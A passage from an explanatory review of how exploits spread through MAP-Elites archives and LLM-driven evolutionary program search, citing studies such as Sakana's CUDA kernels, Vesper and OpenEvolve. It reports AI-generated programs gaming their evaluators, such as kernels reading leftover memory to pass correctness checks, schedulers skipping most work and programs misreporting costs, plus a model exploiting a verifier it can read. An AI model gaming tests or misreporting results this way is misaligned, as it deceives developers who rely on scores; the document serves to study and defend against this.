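At 96% coverage, the worst severity was 0.62, more than ten times the roughly 0.06 it would have been if it had shrunk in proportion to the uncovered share. Between 500 and 1,000 tests, coverage rose from 55% to 82%, but the worst severity did not change.

A real archive is harder to certify than this grid, because the tester doesn't know the true severity of each cell. A failed search is evidence that a repair worked, but it doesn't establish ε.

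### Guarantees based on distance

To limit the worst exploit, a tester needs to know how close every possible exploit is to one that someone has checked. Shihab and Afrin prove that

$$\text{worst gain} \leq \varepsilon + L\,r.$$

Here ε, the audit residual, is the largest gain that remains among the exploits the tester checked after the repair. The covering radius *r* is the greatest distance from any possible exploit to the nearest checked one. *L* is an upper limit on how much the gain can change per unit of distance. If ε is 0.02, *r* is 0.1 and *L* is 0.5, then no exploit can gain more than 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.07.

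Each of these numbers is hard to get. The measure of distance has to cover the whole attack, including the math problem and the exact wording. *L* has to hold for every pair of possible attacks, including untried ones. The tester has to show that no attack lies farther away than *r*. A grid of edit types and sizes provides none of this, since two edits in the same cell can use very different language.

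Shihab and Afrin illustrated the formula with their real archive. They counted two edits of different types as one unit apart, and added up to one more unit for a difference in size. The largest change in gain they observed per unit of distance was 0.46. They then supposed that repair had reduced the gain to 0.02 in the 5, 10, 15 or 20 most severe cells. The formula gave the same limit each time, 0.02 + 0.46 × 1 = 0.48, which was higher than the worst gain of 0.294 they had found before any repair. The limit fell to 0.02 only when all 25 cells were checked.

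The lack of progress came partly from the choice of cells to check. Even 20 cells can leave out one type of edit, which keeps the radius at 1. By the same formula, checking only the middle size of each of the five types would reduce the radius to 0.5 and the limit to 0.25. Five well-spread checks would do better than 20 concentrated on the most severe cells. This supports variety in testing, but that variety does not require MAP-Elites. None of these limits is a guarantee, because the true value of *L* could be higher than 0.46 and the distances ignore differences in wording.

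### Retesting after a fix

After RAID produces its collection of strategies, playtesters still have to decide which ones are exploits. They can review the 19 from its longer run by hand, but a collection of thousands would need an automatic filter first, and someone would have to design that filter before knowing what all the exploits look like.

Developers then need to know whether their repairs worked. Running RAID once more is not enough, because its two runs differed even though nobody had changed the game. If a working exploit appeared in half of all runs, one run without it would be weak evidence of a fix. Five runs would reduce the chance of missing it to about 3%, but at 14 hours per ten-round run, they would take 70 hours of computing.

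Testing a repair with the agents from the first run doesn't settle whether it worked either. Fuchs and colleagues note that these agents depend so closely on the game's exact behavior that a slight change to the goalie can make them fail. An old agent might stop scoring because the goalie now starts a little farther to the left, even though a human player could adjust and score as easily as before. Fuchs and colleagues therefore want playtesters to check each repair by carrying out the strategy themselves.

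Zeng and colleagues' results show that a list of old exploits can be misleading. A tester who tried only the known exploits after the repeated repairs would have greatly underestimated how many ways to cheat were left. Claude Opus 5's attacks succeeded 5.2% of the time when it was given descriptions of publicly known exploits, 12.1% when it had no such hints, and 63.1% when it could see the verifier's code.

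## What goes wrong when exploits fill the archive

Exploits are a harder problem for someone who built an archive to collect good solutions than for a tester, because the exploits may have replaced those solutions. A tester can throw the exploits away after repairing the flaws they revealed in the simulator or judge.

### How an exploit evicts honest elites

Researchers often judge an archive by adding up the scores of its elites. *GAE* (2026), which describes a system that evolves scientific programs, gives the formula for this sum, known as the QD-score:

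$$\mathrm{QD}(A) = \sum_{\text{filled cells } c} f(A[c])$$

Here *A*[*c*] is the elite in cell *c*, and *f* is its score. A new solution replaces an elite only if it scores higher, so if no score is negative, the sum never falls. It keeps rising even when the new solutions are exploits.

Suppose a developer wants fast programs for a calculation. The score is the speedup over a standard program, and the archive has six cells, each for a different range of code lengths. At first, programs that do the calculation fill all six, with speedups of 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.3. The search then finds a program that skips the calculation and returns an answer left over in the computer's memory. The test records a speedup of 50, so this program replaces the one in the third cell. Later mutations lengthen its code by adding comments, and two of the longer copies replace the programs in the fourth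 and fifth cells.

| Stage | Honest elites | Best honest speedup | Summed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exploit | 6 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| Exploit takes one cell | 5 | 1.5 | 56.4 |
| Copies take two more | 3 | 1.3 | 153.7 |

The summed score is now 19 times as high, but the archive has lost half its honest programs, including the two fastest. It also can't recover by itself. An honest program with a speedup of 2.0 would be the best yet, but if it belonged in one of those three cells, the search would throw it away for scoring less than 50.

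Repairing the test doesn't bring the old programs back either, because basic MAP-Elites discards the lower-scoring program when two compete for the same cell. To recover them, the developer needs a separate log. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes a system that records every submitted program with its source code and result, so a developer could rescore them all and rebuild the grid.

The archive still has three honest programs, so the developer is better off than with a search that kept only its best program, which would have returned just the exploit. The archive would have five honest programs if the exploit had worked at only one length of code, because an exploit competes only with programs in its own cell. The harm therefore depends on how easily an exploit can move to other cells.

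### Archives of computer programs

Researchers can now test this concern in practice with evolutionary program search, in which a language model mutates existing programs by rewriting them. The best-known systems are Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and an open-source reproduction called OpenEvolve.

As Nichols, Parasyris and colleagues (2026) describe in *Record-Remix-Replay*, these systems pick programs from a MAP-Elites grid, put them in a prompt and ask a language model for an improved version. They then run the new program and place it in the grid according to features such as its length and its difference from other programs. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve's developers published few details of their database, but OpenEvolve uses the usual MAP-Elites replacement rule.

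OpenEvolve also divides its programs among several islands, which are separately evolving populations, each with its own grid. Programs occasionally migrate between islands. This helps good ideas spread without making every island the same, but migration usually favors high scores, so it also favors exploits. In a common version described by Nichols and colleagues, a top program from elsewhere replaces the lower-scoring half of each island. *AgenticEvolve* uses a milder rule. It gives the language model the highest-scoring elites from each island's two neighbors, which the model can use or ignore.

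Some descriptors make it easy for an exploit to spread within a grid too. *MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) measures a program's complexity by the number of characters in its code. Adding a comment changes a program's length without affecting how it works, whereas changing the body of a robot that exploits a simulator may stop it from working. When a language model rewrites an exploit at a different length, it may therefore put a copy in another cell by accident.

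Li and colleagues also use the score itself as a descriptor, which could protect honest programs. An exploit with a speedup of 50 would belong in a different cell from an honest program with a speedup of 1.6, so it couldn't evict the honest program. But the protection depends on how the grid divides the scores. If it cuts the range from 0 to 50 into ten equal intervals, all speedups below 5 share one interval. Honest programs of similar length and style would then compete for a single cell, and only the fastest would survive.

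### Vesper's second agent

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, warn that a single exploit with an inflated score can dominate parent selection, spread through the population and make the rest of the search almost meaningless. Their system, Vesper, uses islands but has no MAP-Elites grid.

This could happen with Vesper's settings. Each island holds up to five programs, and 70% of parents come from the top 20% by score. On a full island, the top 20% is one program, so an exploit with the highest score would be the parent of about 70% of new programs. In a MAP-Elites grid with 25 filled cells, each equally likely to supply a parent, the same exploit in one cell would be the parent of 4%, however high its score. Its share could grow only if it filled more cells.

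Vesper uses a second agent to keep exploits from becoming parents. After a program passes the evaluation, this agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring method. Vesper excludes any program that the agent flags.

Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on the problem of fitting 26 non-overlapping circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best human solution scores 2.634. They compared versions with and without the second agent, and with and without letting the main agent look up earlier attempts, and ran each version twice.

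| Model | Could look up earlier attempts | Programs flagged as exploits | Best valid score with second agent | Best valid score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

Without the second agent, the stronger model produced programs that scored more than 10 billion. Such scores are easy to rule out, because the circles have to fit inside a square with an area of 1. If their radii are *r*₁ to *r*₂₆, then

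$$\sum r_i \;\leq\; \sqrt{26 \sum r_i^2} \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{26}{\pi}} \approx 2.88.$$

Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3 before reporting the best valid result. A limit like this catches absurd scores, but it would miss an exploit that scored 2.7.

The results don't show that exploits harmed the search. Ishibashi and colleagues write that the second agent improved the stronger model's results, but the model's best score with that agent was the same in one comparison and slightly lower in the other. Checking the programs also uses part of the budget, and the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs when the second agent was on. With only two runs of each version, some of the differences could be due to luck. The search may also have found its best legitimate solution before any exploit took over.

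### MadEvolve's new score

Li and colleagues removed an exploit by changing the score. They used their system, MadEvolve, which combines a MAP-Elites grid with islands, to evolve programs that reconstruct how matter was distributed in the early universe. At first, the score was the average accuracy over all distance scales, weighted equally. The search found programs that gave up a lot of accuracy at large scales for slight gains at small ones. These programs scored well but were scientifically useless, because most of the signal cosmologists want is at large scales.

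For example, suppose a program loses 0.20 in accuracy at each of the two largest of ten scales and gains 0.06 at each of the other eight. The total changes by −0.40 + 0.48 = +0.08, so the average rises by 0.008. Averaging had a similar effect on the process reward models, where good steps made up for a bad one.

A grid gives little protection against this kind of exploit, because the trade raises a program's score whatever its length. Li and colleagues added a penalty for programs whose accuracy at large scales fell below a minimum, and they report this effectively eliminated the problem. They don't say how many programs had exploited the old score.

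Adding a penalty to the score removes an exploit's advantage in every cell at once, while a second agent has to recognize each copy. But Li and colleagues had to understand the flaw before they could write the penalty, whereas an agent that reads code might catch a trick that nobody has thought of.

### How often programs exploit their tests

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measures exploitation on a larger scale. Agents repeatedly improved programs using one set of tests, and the researchers ran the programs on tests hidden from the agents. On KernelBench, a set of tasks for speeding up calculations on graphics processors, 73.8% of the optimizations improved the visible results but not the hidden ones. On ALE-Bench, which involves designing algorithms, the figure was 46.8%. The overall rate rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of optimization to 57.8% after 100.

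These rates include both exploits in the narrow sense and programs that fit the visible tests too closely without using a bug, much as a student can memorize practice questions without intending to cheat.

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) counted the winning programs that skipped most of their task or misreported their results. The programs came from OpenEvolve and two similar systems, EvoX and AdaEvolve. Each system used GPT-5 mini and ran 40 times on each of five tasks.

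| Task | What the exploit did | Runs it won |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling 300 database transactions | Scheduled only three | 3 of 120 |
| Sending data between cloud servers | Sent no data | 2 of 113 |
| Sending data between cloud servers | Misreported the cost | 2 of 113 |
| Serving requests to a language model | Served 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Two geometry problems | None found | 0 of 120 each |

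The geometry problems had no exploits because their evaluators checked the answers directly. Exploits also depended on the model. When Oved and colleagues repeated the scheduling task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winners they checked scheduled every transaction.

The scheduling exploit rarely won, but it could take over a run. The program that scheduled three transactions scored about five times the baseline. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used this exploit, and more than a third of the run's programs reached the exploit's score. Counting distinct programs would have counted the same exploit mechanism 69 times.

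This is good evidence that selection spreads exploits, but it doesn't show that the archive was responsible. All three systems select for high scores, so the exploit could have spread even if they hadn't preserved variety. Oved and colleagues also counted programs rather than cells, so their results don't show how many legitimate elites the exploit replaced.

### Sakana's archive of kernels

The company Sakana AI published the best-known archive with exploits in it. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, February 2025) describes a system that evolved kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor, for the 250 tasks in KernelBench. The kernels use CUDA, Nvidia's system for writing them. The archive contained 30,615 kernels, of which 17,481 had passed the correctness test.

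Parts of the system encouraged variety, although its archive was not a MAP-Elites grid. The system could group kernels into three clusters of similar code, take the fastest from each as parents, and prompt a language model to combine them. For a new task, it could also look up kernels from related tasks and use them as examples. An exploit that passed the test could therefore influence other kernels, even on other tasks, though Lange and colleagues did not measure whether this happened.

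According to Import AI (2025), a Twitter user outside the company examined some of the published kernels and noticed that the system had exploited the way the evaluation code used memory. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's statement that the exploit let the system avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases". The company also said it had found other exploits, but it does not seem to have published a total.

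*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which created KernelBench, describes an exploit of this kind. The kernel does nothing, but the memory from which the evaluation code reads its output already contains the right answer. The paper also lists other common exploits. Some programs call an existing library function instead of doing the calculation in a new kernel, and others include a new kernel but never run it.

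A follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), shows how much exploits could distort the results. Its revised system averaged a 3.13x speedup on 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49x without the tasks with known flaws. Some of the fake speedups were between 50x and 120x.

A few exploits can account for a gap that large. If 193 tasks had an average speedup of 1.49 and the other seven each had a fake speedup of 50, the overall average would be about 3.2. A median would hardly change, so it is safer than an average or a sum when some scores may be false. But a median fails too if exploits fill more than half of the cells.

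The follow-up also introduced a stricter set of tests that runs each kernel with different inputs and starting values and measures its speed in several ways. Three language-model checkers also review each kernel for errors before it runs, and they were right 73% to 82% of the time on the kernels used to tune them. These checkers look for ordinary errors and may miss a deliberate trick. Even in the new setup, some kernels for simple operations were too closely fitted to the input size used during the search and did worse on other sizes.

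The original archive may still be useful, because it has an average of about 70 kernels per task that passed the old test. If the fastest kernel is an exploit, a slower one may be legitimate, and a search that kept only the fastest would have no such alternative. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes an attempt to screen the archive. For each of 59 tasks, the researchers had a language model check for gaming in the fastest kernel marked correct. They accepted only kernels with minor problems or none.

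### Whether the archive is worth the risk

Nobody appears to have published a test that runs the same program search with and without an archive and counts the exploits, so the case for keeping an archive is weaker than it could be. *CodeEvolve* (2025) comes close by testing a program search with and without MAP-Elites. The search needed MAP-Elites to beat AlphaEvolve's results, but the paper compares only scores.

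An archive also doesn't always preserve alternatives. Li and colleagues report that in several early runs of MadEvolve, every island ended up with nearly identical programs, despite the grid. They had to adjust how often programs migrated, how many moved, and how the system chose among language models. If an exploit had taken over in those runs, few legitimate alternatives would have been left.

Oved and colleagues question how much the evolutionary systems gain. Researchers often compare evolution with independent sampling, in which a language model writes each program from the task description alone, and they usually give both methods the same number of attempts. But the prompts for evolution also contain earlier programs, so each attempt uses more tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Oved and colleagues counted 16,000 to 39,000 tokens per attempt for evolution and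 4,000 to 6,000 per independent sample.

With the exploits removed and both methods given the same number of tokens, evolution's advantage over sampling was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, and sampling was slightly ahead in one of those 12. Evolution was 23% to 28% better in the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem. This problem asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle between any three of them is as large as possible, and programs for it kept improving over many rounds of editing.

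In one case, removing the exploits mattered more than matching the tokens. AdaEvolve seemed five times as good as sampling on the scheduling task, but its advantage fell to 2% once Oved and colleagues excluded the programs that scheduled only three transactions.

Sampling won't always match evolution so closely. By the end of the comparison, sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks while evolution was still improving, so a larger budget would probably favor evolution. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution was 30% better on average across three of the tasks, and more than 50% better at sending data between cloud servers.

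Independent sampling also limits how far an exploit can spread, because no sample is built from an earlier one. A model may still write the same exploit twice, and the developer can still pick an exploit as the winner, since the highest score may be false. Oved and colleagues applied the same checks to both methods, but they report how often exploits won under evolution and not under sampling, so their results don't show whether evolution finds more exploits.

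Checking the winner of a run takes fairly little compute. Oved and colleagues reran a program only if it would beat the best valid score so far, which meant about six checks per run instead of 200. Checking an archive takes more work because every cell has its own winner. In a grid of 100 cells, the same approach would need at least one check for each filled cell, and more for any cell whose winner turned out to be an exploit.

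### The risk of publishing exploits

An archive of exploits can also help people who want to cheat, so Fuchs and colleagues did not publish which six of their hockey strategies matched known exploits.

This makes cheating harder but not impossible. The study shows where the agents shot from and what types of shot they used, and it includes videos. A player could try the strategies one by one to see which still work. A varied collection is more useful to a cheater than a single exploit, because the player can switch to another strategy after the developers fix the first.

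Keeping an archive secret also makes its exploits harder to find. An outsider was able to discover Sakana's exploit because the company had published its kernels. But Lange and colleagues had suggested using the archive to train other language models. A model trained on kernels labeled as correct could learn to write the exploits among them, so publishing the archive also made it possible for the flaw to spread.

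A developer can often avoid this conflict by fixing a flaw before publishing the exploit. A quick fix isn't always possible, though, and Fuchs and colleagues note that a studio may know about exploits it hasn't been able to fix.
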